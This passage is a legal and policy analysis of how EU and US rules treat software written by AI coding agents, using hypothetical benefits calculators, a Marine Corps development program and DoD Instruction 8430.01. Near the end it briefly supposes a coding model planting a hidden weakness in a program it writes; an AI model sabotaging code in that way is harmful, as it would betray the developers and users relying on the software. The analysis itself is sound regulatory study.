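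- It must release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities.
- It must regularly test and review the product's security, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.
- It must list the product's components in a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory.
- If it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

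A manufacturer that breaches the essential security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this requires a person to read every change, so a manufacturer would not be in breach merely because nobody but the author had reviewed an agent's changes, as happened with most of the agent changes in Amplifying's sample. It might be able to show that automated scans and attack simulations were adequate for the risk. The words "known exploitable" also have a weakness, because a company that never looks for a flaw may not know about it. The duties to assess risk and test the product partly compensate for that. The five-year support period may discourage careless use of agents even more, because the manufacturer must be able to repair its code long after the agent wrote it.

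An SBOM lists a program's components, not who or what wrote them. An open-source library that a coding agent adds to the program belongs on the list, but if the agent writes code that does the same thing, there may be no component to list and no sign that a model was involved. The manufacturer must also document the product's design and development, and could mention its coding agents there, but the Act does not specifically require it to.

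The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap for software that is also a high-risk AI system. The European Parliament and Council have added a provision to the AI Act under which such a system counts as meeting that Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies after a product has harmed someone. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Liability is strict. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

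A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a model made the mistake, or that trusting the model was reasonable. It can argue that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defense. The defense doesn't cover a bug that an ordinary code review would have found.

The directive also gives companies some reason to keep records. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. However, the order covers only evidence the manufacturer already has, and the directive does not require companies to record which code came from an agent as they build the product.

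Recital 13 treats software as a product but excludes information, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software". If an agent writes source code for an insulin pump, and the pump's maker turns it into a working program and sells the pump, the agent's source code is information, but the pump and its software are products. A patient who receives the wrong dose can claim against the pump's maker.

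A claim against the agent's vendor would be much harder. The agent is itself software, so the patient might argue that it was a defective product because it wrote dangerous code. The vendor could answer that the agent supplied information, and that the pump's maker decided to use it. No court can have ruled on this yet under the new directive. The distinction between source code and a program is also less clear for languages such as Python, because companies often distribute Python programs as source code that the customer's computer runs. The word "mere" in the exclusion for source code suggests that it covers code supplied as text to read or reuse, and that a program supplied to run is still a product.

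The Commission's marking guidelines exempt source code from marking because it is meant for machines, while the directive excludes it from liability because it is information, like a book. These reasons are nearly opposite, though each makes sense for its own purpose. Together, the two exclusions mean that an agent's vendor does not have to mark the source code the agent produces and is unlikely to be liable for it as a product.

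### What remains uncovered for calculator B

The legal requirements depend on whether the agency builds B or buys it. The table assumes the narrow reading of the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes B.

| Rule | The agency builds B with a coding agent | A supplier builds B with an agent and sells it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | None for B | None for B |
| Marking | None for the code | None for the code |
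| AI literacy | The agency's duty | The supplier's duty |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Does not apply | Applies if B is installed software that can connect to a network |
| Product Liability Directive | No compensation for lost benefits | No compensation for lost benefits |

The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to the agency's own version because recital 16 excludes software that a public body develops exclusively for its own use. The Act may also not cover B if a supplier runs it as a website on its own servers. NIS2, an EU directive on the security of organizations' networks, may still apply to the agency or the supplier. But under these laws, a wrong income limit is a cybersecurity vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it.

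The Product Liability Directive fails for a different reason. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A household that B wrongly refuses has lost money, and under recital 24, purely economic loss does not create liability by itself.

On the wide reading of the definition, B would be a high-risk AI system because Annex III covers benefits decisions made by public authorities. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that this includes decisions made on their behalf. The provider would then have to document the model's role under Annex IV and test the calculator's accuracy. If B was in use before 2 December 2027 and its design did not change significantly, the provider would have until 2 August 2030 to meet these duties.

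The version of the calculator that an agent rewrites every night would face the high-risk duties on either reading, because the agent and the calculator operate as one system. The European Commission similarly assesses linked AI systems as a whole, so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting them up. It adds that a provider can't escape high-risk status just by requiring human involvement. Having an official approve each night's version would therefore help the provider avoid these duties only if it made the calculator a separate finished program rather than one step in a continuous service.

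If B is a single finished program and the narrow reading is right, none of the laws above requires anyone to:

- record that a model wrote B, or which model it was;
- have a person read the code before the agency uses it;
- check B's income limits against the policy manual;
- compensate a household for benefits it lost through an error in B.

The household can usually appeal against the refusal under national law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. Both protections would apply equally if a human programmer had written B's code, and both generally depend on someone noticing that a particular decision was wrong.

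## How NIST and US civilian agencies define AI and draw system boundaries

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act. Instead, a federal agency that wants to use calculator B has to consider two sets of rules for agencies' own technology. One is a memorandum on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The other predates coding agents and requires an official to accept the security risk of a computer system before the agency runs it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, wrote the procedure for accepting that risk and publishes voluntary guidance on AI.

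State governments run SNAP and Medicaid day to day, so neither set of rules normally covers their calculators. Suppose instead that the Social Security Administration builds the three calculators for Supplemental Security Income, a federal program for older or disabled people with little money.

### Three definitions of AI

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that operates with some level of autonomy and, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This is close to the EU definition but does not require the system to infer anything. Read literally, it covers calculator A, which is a machine-based system that produces decisions. NIST probably did not intend to include ordinary if-then code, but this has little practical effect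 because the framework is voluntary.

Congress wrote a narrower definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now at 15 U.S.C. 9401. Under it, AI perceives its environment, turns those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses "model inference" to formulate options for information or action. Calculator C fits this definition, but A doesn't. The language model that wrote B also fits, though B itself does none of these things. The act organizes federal AI research, and its definition places no duties on people who build or use AI unless another text adopts it, as President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI did.

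Section 238(g) of the 2019 defense authorization act matters most to civilian agencies, although Congress wrote it for the Defense Department. It has five overlapping descriptions, and a system needs to fit only one:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience;
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
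- a system meant to think or act like a human, such as a neural network;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system meant to act rationally, such as a software agent that plans and acts to reach a goal.

The second description is extremely broad. It arguably covers all three calculators, and perhaps a pocket calculator as well, because a caseworker uses cognition to work out whether a household qualifies.

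### OMB's exclusion for human-defined rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025; OMB memorandum M-25-21) adopted the definition of AI in section 238(g) for nearly all executive agencies, including independent regulators. It governs only the agencies' own use of AI and gives the public no rights to rely on in court. It appears to still be in force, since OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement in July 2026 and agencies were still arguing about its categories in September.

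M-25-21 narrows the statutory definition with four points of "technical context". The first expressly includes generative AI, so C is inside the definition. The second excludes A because it rules out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and it gives robotic process automation, meaning scripts that click through forms as a clerk would, as an example.

As with recital 12 of the EU's AI Act, it is unclear for B whether "human-defined" means that a human decided the rule or wrote its code. The exclusion matters more in the US, because section 238(g) is so broad that B might count as AI if the exclusion does not apply. B also can't be left out just because its code is simple, since Vought's third point rules out treating any system as too simple to qualify.

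Two other passages in M-25-21 support excluding B, whose functions run without a model. The memo's requirements apply to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", and its separate definition of an AI system covers software that "operates in whole or in part using" machine learning or other AI. That definition includes "static" machine learning, so it would cover a decision tree learned from old cases and then frozen. The memo has nothing like the European Commission's passages about the building phase, so the case for excluding B is stronger under the memo than under EU law.

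| Definition | Whom it binds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Yes, if read literally | Yes, if read literally | Yes |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Nobody, unless another text adopts it | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Section 238(g), as OMB applies it | Executive agencies | No | Probably not | Yes |

M-25-21 covers AI that agencies develop, acquire or use. An agency that has a coding agent write software is using AI, so it has to assess whether that use is high-impact, even if the software itself is not AI.

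### Whether writing code can be high-impact

AI is *high-impact* when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. For high-impact uses, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment;
- write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews;
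- monitor the AI's performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight;
- give affected people a way to appeal;
- accept feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. Vought also lists purposes, including deciding benefit claims, for which AI is presumed high-impact if it is a principal basis for an agency's decision. C would qualify if the agency acts on its answers.

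The memo does not limit the kinds of output that can serve as the principal basis for a decision, so code might count. When B refuses a household, a programmer can trace the refusal to a line of code that a model wrote. One of the presumed purposes is the "design, construction, or testing" of equipment, systems or public infrastructure that would endanger safety if they failed. Most of that work is finished before anyone uses the product, so OMB evidently did not mean to restrict the category to AI that runs in the finished product. An agency that relies on a model's design for a flood barrier could be covered even if the barrier contains no computer.

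On the other hand, a refusal by B arguably rests on the benefit rules, which the code only carries out. The agency's decision to install B may rest on its tests and reviews, with the model's draft only a starting point. According to a footnote in M-25-21, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact area without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The presumption about design also concerns physical safety, and no similar presumption covers the design of benefits software.

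The answer probably depends on what the agency did with the code. If its staff checked every rule against the policy manual, the manual is more likely to be the principal basis for a refusal. If they only ran a few tests before installing the program, each refusal depends on the model's reading of the manual, especially where the manual was unclear. Human approval of the code would not settle the question, because under the memo AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

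Agencies have often read the test narrowly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's study of agencies' AI inventories, identified 32 uses that had counted as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but lost their high-risk label in 2025. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement left out uses that were not the principal basis, while Customs and Border Protection labeled uses high-impact even when it noted that the output was not the sole basis.

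FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact that agencies decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would probably cover C even when a caseworker makes the final decision. It is less clear whether it would cover the agent that wrote B, because that agent helped make the rules but never processed a claim.

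In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), even though pre-employment screening is one of the purposes presumed to be high-impact. The next month, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general wanted the agency to classify high-impact uses better. If AI that helps assess applicants can fall outside the high-impact category, few agencies are likely to include AI that wrote a program months before anyone applied.

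The penalty also suits run-time AI better. An agency that does not follow the required practices must safely stop using "the AI functionality". For C, that means switching off the model, but for B, the agency could stop using the coding agent and keep all the code it wrote.

### Coding tools in the AI inventories

Federal agencies outside defense and intelligence must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses, including "Generating code using AI", that an agency may report collectively instead of describing each one. The agency must still list any high-impact use individually.

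The US International Trade Commission (USITC) reports using Microsoft 365 Copilot for code generation, with between 1 and 100 users. OSHRC (2025), a small agency that hears workplace safety disputes, marks code generation as not in use. These entries give the number of people who have a tool, but not how many programs the agency made with it, how much of the code came from a model, or what the programs do.

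Some coding tools also appear as individual entries. GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing and property, lists an internal chatbot whose uses include drafting working code. It also lists the ReDux Toolkit, then in development, which is meant to help move old applications to new programming languages and document what they do. An agency could use such a tool to rewrite benefits software that has run for decades. The inventory would list the tool but might not list the rewritten software if no AI runs in it.

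There seems to be no governmentwide count of coding assistants. The totals for all AI uses are also less precise than they look. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 individual uses from 56 agencies, while Brookings counts more than 3,600 from 41 agencies, including 445 high-impact ones. Some agencies listed programming languages for statistics, such as R and Stata, as AI uses, and others did not. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. Many of those employees could ask it for code, but the figure does not show how many do.

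OMB's form for individual entries has a field for whether a project includes custom-developed code, but none for whether AI wrote that code. Even if such a field were added, agencies might leave it blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information.

### Authorization and the boundary around a system

All three calculators need an *authorization to operate* (ATO), a senior official's formal acceptance of the risk of running an information system. This requirement does not depend on whether the system contains AI. Vought keeps it separate from the review of AI risk, so C needs both. Agencies reach an ATO through NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has a similar name to the voluntary AI framework but is mandatory for federal agencies. It has seven steps:

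1. **Prepare.** The agency assigns responsibilities and draws the *authorization boundary*, the line around the components that one authorization will cover.
2. **Categorize.** It rates as low, moderate or high the harm that would follow if someone exposed the system's information, altered it improperly or made it unavailable.
3. **Select.** It chooses security and privacy controls from a NIST catalog called SP 800-53, starting with the standard set for that rating.
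4. **Implement.** It puts the controls in place and documents them.
5. **Assess.** An assessor checks whether the controls work.
6. **Authorize.** The senior official reviews the results and accepts the remaining risk or refuses.
7. **Monitor.** The agency watches for changes and new threats, and a major change can lead to a new assessment.

For B, the boundary would enclose the eligibility code, the table of income limits, the database of applicants and the servers they run on. It would usually leave out the coding agent, which worked on a programmer's machine or the agent vendor's servers and is absent when B handles a claim. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, is outside the boundary for the same reason. NIST uses the term *enabling system* for something that supports a system during its life but is not necessarily present where the system operates.

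The agent may still need a separate authorization. If the agency's programmers use it, it belongs to their development environment, which is another information system. If it is a cloud service, it would normally go through FedRAMP, the government's program for approving such services. That review covers matters such as who can control the agent and whether it could leak the agency's code, but not whether it read the benefits manual correctly. If a contractor writes B on its own machines, there may be no federal authorization for the agent.

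Even C's model may be outside C's boundary, because an agency can exclude a connected system that has its own authorization. But C sends applicants' details to the model every time it runs, and the official responsible for C has to consider the risk of that connection. B has no such connection, so its official can authorize it without learning that an agent was involved.

The catalog of controls gives assessors one way to find out. For systems rated moderate or high, the standard set includes control SA-15, which requires developers to document their development process and the tools and settings they used. A coding agent is a development tool, so B's documentation should arguably name it. SA-15 doesn't require a record of which lines the agent wrote. Control SA-11 requires developers to plan and carry out tests, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

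None of this is likely to catch a wrong income limit, because the framework protects information from improper changes and this limit was wrong from the start. B could have excellent security and still refuse people who qualify.

The calculator that an agent rewrites every night is different, because the agent can change the live program. The agency would have to include the agent within the boundary or treat it as a connected system with power over the calculator. Brookings also notes that an ATO rests on an assessment at one point in time. Companies and others have complained to the government that this suits AI badly. Because the calculator would keep changing after approval, the official would have to approve the way the agent makes and tests changes, and then keep checking that this process works. Vought has told agencies to update their policies on continuous authorization for AI, but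 has not said how that should work for an agent that writes code.

### NIST's guidance on secure development

The authorization boundary shows which components an official has approved, while secure development guidance covers how to build them. NIST's main text on this is SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework, finalized in February 2022. It tells software producers to protect their development tools, check code for flaws, test the program and respond to vulnerabilities. It applies to all software, including AI-written code, although it dates from before coding agents were common. It lets an organization choose whether people read the code, tools analyze it, or both, so a company can follow the framework without anyone reading code an agent wrote.

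NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) is a draft revision, and comments on it closed on 30 January 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

SP 800-218A, which NIST finalized in July 2024, mentions generative AI in its title but is intended more for the people who built the language model behind the coding agent than for those who used the agent to build B. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* web page describes it as adding practices "specific to AI model development". SP 800-218A briefly addresses AI-written code, which it does not distinguish from human-written code, on the assumption that developers should evaluate all source code before use. This reasonable principle applies equally to A and B.

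A third project adapts the SP 800-53 security controls to AI through *overlays*, which are sets of controls adjusted for a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The overlay for single agents should help an agency secure a coding agent, for example by limiting which files it can change. That could prevent some harm to the software the agent writes, but the overlay protects the agent and would not make B an AI system. For AI developers, NIST (2025) proposes to link the security controls to the practices in SP 800-218A.

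| Guidance | Building AI | Using AI to build other software | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218 | Yes, as software | Yes, through its general rules for all code | Version 1.1 final; 1.2 in draft |
| SP 800-218A | Yes, its main subject | Only in passing | Final |
| Control overlays for AI | Yes, in the overlay for developers | Partly, by securing the agent | In development |

None of the overlays appears to be final. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline for predictive AI, which it plans to turn into two reports. It asked for comments by 13 February to use in a first public draft.

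OMB used to require agencies to obtain assurances, based on the secure development framework (SP 800-218), that suppliers had developed their software securely. It withdrew the two memoranda behind this requirement on 23 January 2026, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains. An agency can still write the framework into a contract, but a company that sells B to an agency without that contract term has no general federal duty to follow the framework.

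## How the US Defense Department authorizes software written with AI

In January 2026, a Marine Corps training program in Monterey, California, claimed that the applications its students build with AI "are not AI systems". The program, Expert-Driven Development, teaches service members who know their own jobs well to build software for their units with a language model's help. Morgan (2026), in *Compliance Assessment*, a brief by a staff sergeant, compares the program with the Defense Department's rules on AI. The part about authorization rests on this argument:

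1. The Department's cybersecurity guide for AI applies to AI systems, meaning trained models, the infrastructure behind them and their use in operations.
2. The students' applications contain no model. The AI is "scaffolding" that helps to build an application and is absent when it runs.
3. The applications are therefore not AI systems, and the guide's controls for AI systems do not apply to them.
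4. They run on Microsoft platforms that the Department has already authorized, and an ordinary application can inherit its host platform's authorization to operate (ATO).
5. They therefore need no separate authorization as AI systems.

Morgan compares AI to a power drill. A drill manufacturer needs a safety certification, but a person who builds a shelf with an approved drill does not, and the result is an ordinary shelf. Similarly, the students' applications resemble calculator B, which was written by a model but runs without one.

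The brief is the program's own interpretation, not Department policy. Morgan works to promote the program he was assessing, and he marked every requirement he checked as covered. But the argument has apparently worked at least once, since he reports that MCD Tutoring, an application with 440 users, received its authorization to operate (ATO) by inheritance.

The drill is a good comparison for deciding who has to certify the tool, but it understates what the tool does. A drill makes a hole where its user points it, while a model that writes a tutoring application may also determine how the application stores students' records and who can see them, and a user who isn't a programmer may not notice. Someone still has to inspect the finished application, and Morgan's program requires peer review and testing before a unit uses one.

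### What the Tailoring Guide covers

The guide in the first premise, the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), helps security staff choose and adapt controls for AI, such as limits on who can change a model. Most of the guide is advice, and the Department's organizations can meet the underlying security policies in other ways.

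The guide covers AI systems that the Department uses or operates, or that a contractor operates for it. Its glossary's definition of an AI system includes software that "solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication". This definition closely resembles the second description of AI in section 238(g) and is just as broad. Read literally, it could cover an application that plans a student's lessons, even if a person wrote all the code.

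The rest of the guide suggests a narrower meaning. It describes a deployed AI system as an AI model plus an *infrastructure layer*, meaning the computers, storage and networks that host it. The threats it lists include poisoned training data and attempts to reverse-engineer a model, neither of which can affect an application without a model. Morgan's first three premises therefore seem right, although the glossary alone would not support them.

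The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing, supports the same conclusion. It applies to systems that incorporate AI, and contrasts them with conventional systems "where decision logic is manually coded". MCD Tutoring fits neither description, because a model may have written its logic but no model runs in it. However, the manual's tests measure things like a trained model's accuracy on new data, and MCD Tutoring has no model to test. The manual also excludes generative AI until the Department has better procedures for testing it.

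The guide gives less support to the claim about inheritance. Every Department system needs authorization, with or without AI, and an authorization covers only what is inside the system's boundary. Whether an application falls inside its host platform's boundary depends on how the responsible official drew the boundary and what the application does, so containing no AI isn't enough to place it there. Even if the platform supplies secure logins and encrypted storage, the application can still show one student's records to another.

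Whether an application needs a separate authorization is also a poor test of whether it contains AI. Under the guide, a model doesn't need its own ATO. The infrastructure layer needs one, and the team adds a security assessment of the model to the same file. Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization, though the official can insist on one. So MCD Tutoring might avoid a separate authorization even if it sent every student's question to a model. The team would still have to supply evidence about the model, such as its source, its training and the results of security scans. Leaving the model out of the finished application mainly saves the team from having to produce that evidence.

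A Defense Department working group's advice is less favorable to the program. According to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, AI-generated code must fit within the system's existing authorization boundary or trigger a formal update. The working group doesn't make an exception for applications that run without AI. This is compatible with inheritance, but someone has to check whether the new code fits.

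### What the September 2026 instruction requires

The Department has since issued a rule that directly addresses AI used to build software. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), or DoW Instruction 8430.01, took effect on 8 September 2026 and binds the Department's organizations, though they can request exceptions. "DoW" stands for "Department of War", the name the Defense Department now uses in its documents.

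It applies to all software throughout its life, regardless of cost. Many of its security requirements refer to "covered software", which the glossary defines as any software that the Department, or someone acting for it, develops, acquires, integrates or operates. The definition does not mention AI. All three calculators would be covered software if the Department used them, so nobody would need to decide whether B is an AI system before applying those requirements.

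The instruction's main exception is for software developed with funds for basic research, applied research, advanced technology development, or advanced components and prototypes. A laboratory using these funds can have an experimental coding agent write a prototype navigation program without following these rules. The instruction applies once the program moves into acquisition or operational use, and the laboratory may then have trouble identifying the models it used if nobody recorded them.

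Paragraph 3.6, "AI in Software Development", makes developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI generates or changes. It classifies such code as "unverified input". Programmers usually treat data typed in by a stranger this way and check it before the program acts on it.

The paragraph requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. It also requires all AI-generated code to go through the same review and security testing as manually written code, or similar. Before the code joins the codebase, it must be checked explicitly for security flaws, logical errors, subtle bugs and possible copyright problems, among other things. The instruction does not require a person to do this for less critical code, so an automated review might be enough.

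Suppose the Department has a model write a calculator like B for a military family allowance. A wrong income limit is a logical error, which the reviewer has to look for. This improves on the authorization process for civilian agencies, which concentrates on security. But the limit is probably not security- or safety-critical, so the instruction may not require a person to approve it. An agent could perhaps rewrite the calculator every night if another program reviewed each change.

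The working group's guidance on Code.mil describes six levels of autonomy for an AI agent, from level 0, where it only gives advice, to level 5, where it merges or deploys its own changes. The group recommends levels 1 and 2 for broad use, with a person reviewing the changes before anyone applies them. Level 5 requires executive authorization, and the group does not recommend it for most environments. The group also warns that approval becomes "compliance theater" if reviewers can't keep up with the volume of AI output.

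The instruction also restricts which tools developers can use. For the Department's proprietary software, its organizations may use only AI tools that have formal cybersecurity approval and were developed according to the Tailoring Guide's requirements. The vendor must guarantee by contract that it will not use government data or prompts to train outside models, and the Department must be able to audit how people use the tool. Developers may not put non-public code or documents into a generative AI service unless it is approved and hosted on the Department's own systems. The guide was mostly advice in 2025, but its requirements now apply to the coding tool (the drill in Morgan's analogy), even though they do not apply to the software built with it (the shelf).

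This could affect an optional course in Morgan's program, in which Marines practice building sample applications with made-up data, using commercial tools such as Claude and ChatGPT on personal laptops. The instruction probably doesn't cover the exercise, but if a Marine later copied the code into a unit's application, Department software would contain code written with an unapproved tool.

Parts of paragraph 3.6 go beyond build-time AI. The Department of War requires performance benchmarks before each "AI-enabled capability" is deployed and continuous monitoring afterward. Software that uses AI must also detect and monitor unintended bias. These duties suit calculator C but would make little sense for B. However, a coding agent might count as an AI-enabled capability, since the instruction does not define the term.

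### MCD Tutoring under both documents

Morgan calls MCD Tutoring a proof of concept, but the research exception probably does not cover it. The exception depends on the kind of funding and ends when software goes into operational use. MCD Tutoring has 440 users, so it is in operational use in the ordinary sense of the term.

| Question about MCD Tutoring | Tailoring Guide, July 2025 | Instruction 8430.01, September 2026 |
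|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Probably not | This makes little difference |
| Does it need authorization? | Yes, like every Department system | Yes |
| Can it rely on its host's authorization? | Possibly, depending on the boundary | Possibly, with more evidence |
| Does it need a software bill of materials? | Not under the guide's rule for AI models | Yes |
| Must a person review AI-written code? | No specific rule | Yes, for security- or safety-critical changes |
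| Which AI tools may developers use? | Authorized tools | Authorized tools built to the guide's requirements |
| Must the team record which model wrote it? | No | Probably |

Much of Morgan's argument still holds under the instruction. MCD Tutoring contains no model, is not an AI system, and may still be able to use the Microsoft platform's authorization. But Morgan also argued that the most rigorous requirements, including software bills of materials and automated development pipelines, apply to organizations that build and deploy AI systems. That is out of date, because the instruction now requires a software bill of materials, an automated build process and a verifiable build history for all covered software. The team has to supply this evidence for the authorization process even if the application contains no AI.

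The program's students already learn to label each step of a workflow as human or AI, and a unit's procedures call for documentation of the proposal, design, review and approval. But a label reading "AI" would not satisfy the new instruction, which requires the team to record the particular models and versions. The instruction sets no transition period for existing applications and does not specify whether a team must reconstruct records for code it wrote before September 2026, but the next change that a model makes to MCD Tutoring should have a record.

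### Which software needs a record of models

Paragraph 3.6.f requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". The record goes in the software's evidence package, to allow risk assessment and traceability of "AI-driven components". The glossary doesn't define that phrase, which leaves the paragraph ambiguous.

"AI-driven component" would normally mean a component that AI operates, such as the part of calculator C that queries a model about each case. On that reading, the record might be required only for software with AI inside it, so B would not need one. The paragraph's title, "AI Component Transparency", gives this reading some support.

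An "AI-driven" component could also mean one that AI produced, which would include B's eligibility code. This seems the better reading. The first sentence contains the duty and plainly covers models that generate software, while the reference to AI-driven components only explains the purpose. Paragraph 3.6 is about using AI to develop software. The draft instruction also supports this reading, because Code.mil describes it as introducing an "AI Bill of Materials" for models, training data and behavioral definitions (the standing instructions that tell an agent how to act) used in software development. The final text dropped that name and does not mention behavioral definitions.

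Because the first sentence includes testing, the record could even cover calculator A. If people wrote all of A's code but a model wrote the tests, the team would still have to name that model. This is sensible, because faulty tests can miss a human programmer's mistake.

"Significant datasets" is harder to interpret. It could mean the data the vendor used to train the model, which the vendor may not disclose, or material the developers supplied, such as a policy manual with the allowance rules a model used to write a calculator. The manual would be far more useful than a list of training data for investigating a wrong income limit, but a developer could reasonably think that a manual is not a dataset.

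The record can also omit the prompts, the lines that each model wrote and the reviewer's name, since the instruction does not require them. Code.mil's earlier *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* went further, recommending that teams attribute generated code in the software bill of materials and consider tracking prompts as well. It compared this with the use of engineering tools that turn a diagram or mathematical model into code, whose output teams already document.

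### A ban on DeepSeek in contract work

Instruction 8430.01 lets developers use an approved model as long as they check and record its work. Congress has also prohibited developers from using certain models, however carefully they check the code. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, archived by AGORA, bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, and from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20 percent stake.

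Section 1532 requires the Secretary of Defense to remove this AI from the Department's systems and devices. It also forbids a contractor to "use" the AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department". A contractor whose programmer has DeepSeek write code for a Department contract is using it to perform that contract, so the ban applies even if the model runs on the contractor's own computer and is not part of the delivered program.

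The contractor can't avoid the ban by having a person review every line of code. The Secretary can waive it in particular cases for research, testing, certain military operations or mission-critical functions, but the law has no general exception for AI that isn't part of the finished product.

The ban does not stop contractors from using DeepSeek for unrelated commercial work. It also seems not to cover code that a company wrote with DeepSeek before it had a Department contract, because the ban applies while the company is performing a contract. The duty to remove AI from the Department's systems would not normally cover that code either, because the law targets AI that DeepSeek developed, and a conventional payroll program written by a customer with DeepSeek's model is not such AI. Writing the same program with DeepSeek could therefore be lawful before the contract but a breach during it.

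For other foreign developers, Section 1532 told the Secretary to consider guidance excluding AI from companies that are on certain government lists, based in a "covered nation" or under such a nation's unmitigated influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the covered nations. If the Secretary issues such guidance for a company's AI, contractors cannot use that AI for Department contracts either. The law firm Freshfields advises contractors to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use.

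If a contractor used a banned model, an honest record of models under paragraph 3.6.f would show it, but a contractor willing to break the ban might also leave the model out of the record.

### Whether contractors can write code with Claude

The Department's action against Anthropic, Claude's developer, is harder to apply to code. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March 2026, the Department designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk* under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which led to separate court cases. This status lets the Department exclude a supplier on national security grounds.

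Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced on social media that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered a contractor's subscription to a coding tool. Government lawyers took a much narrower position on section 3252 in court, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They told the judge that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software, even for a national security system. The Department could still forbid this by other means.

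Axios reported in August that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had blocked the section 3252 designation and that the government was expected to appeal. In the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

The section 4713 designation is still in force. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency. Its definition of supply-chain risk includes sabotage or manipulation of a product's "design" and "production", as well as its operation. A coding model that planted a hidden weakness in a program would fit that definition, so the statute can in principle cover AI used to build software.

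It is much less clear that this designation covers using Claude only to write code. A contractor with an ordinary Claude subscription is arguably using a product, like a text editor, rather than hiring Anthropic as a subcontractor. The court's summary of its decision discusses the Department or its contractors integrating Claude into the Department's information systems. It does not mention contractors who use Claude to write code but deliver a program that does not contain Claude.

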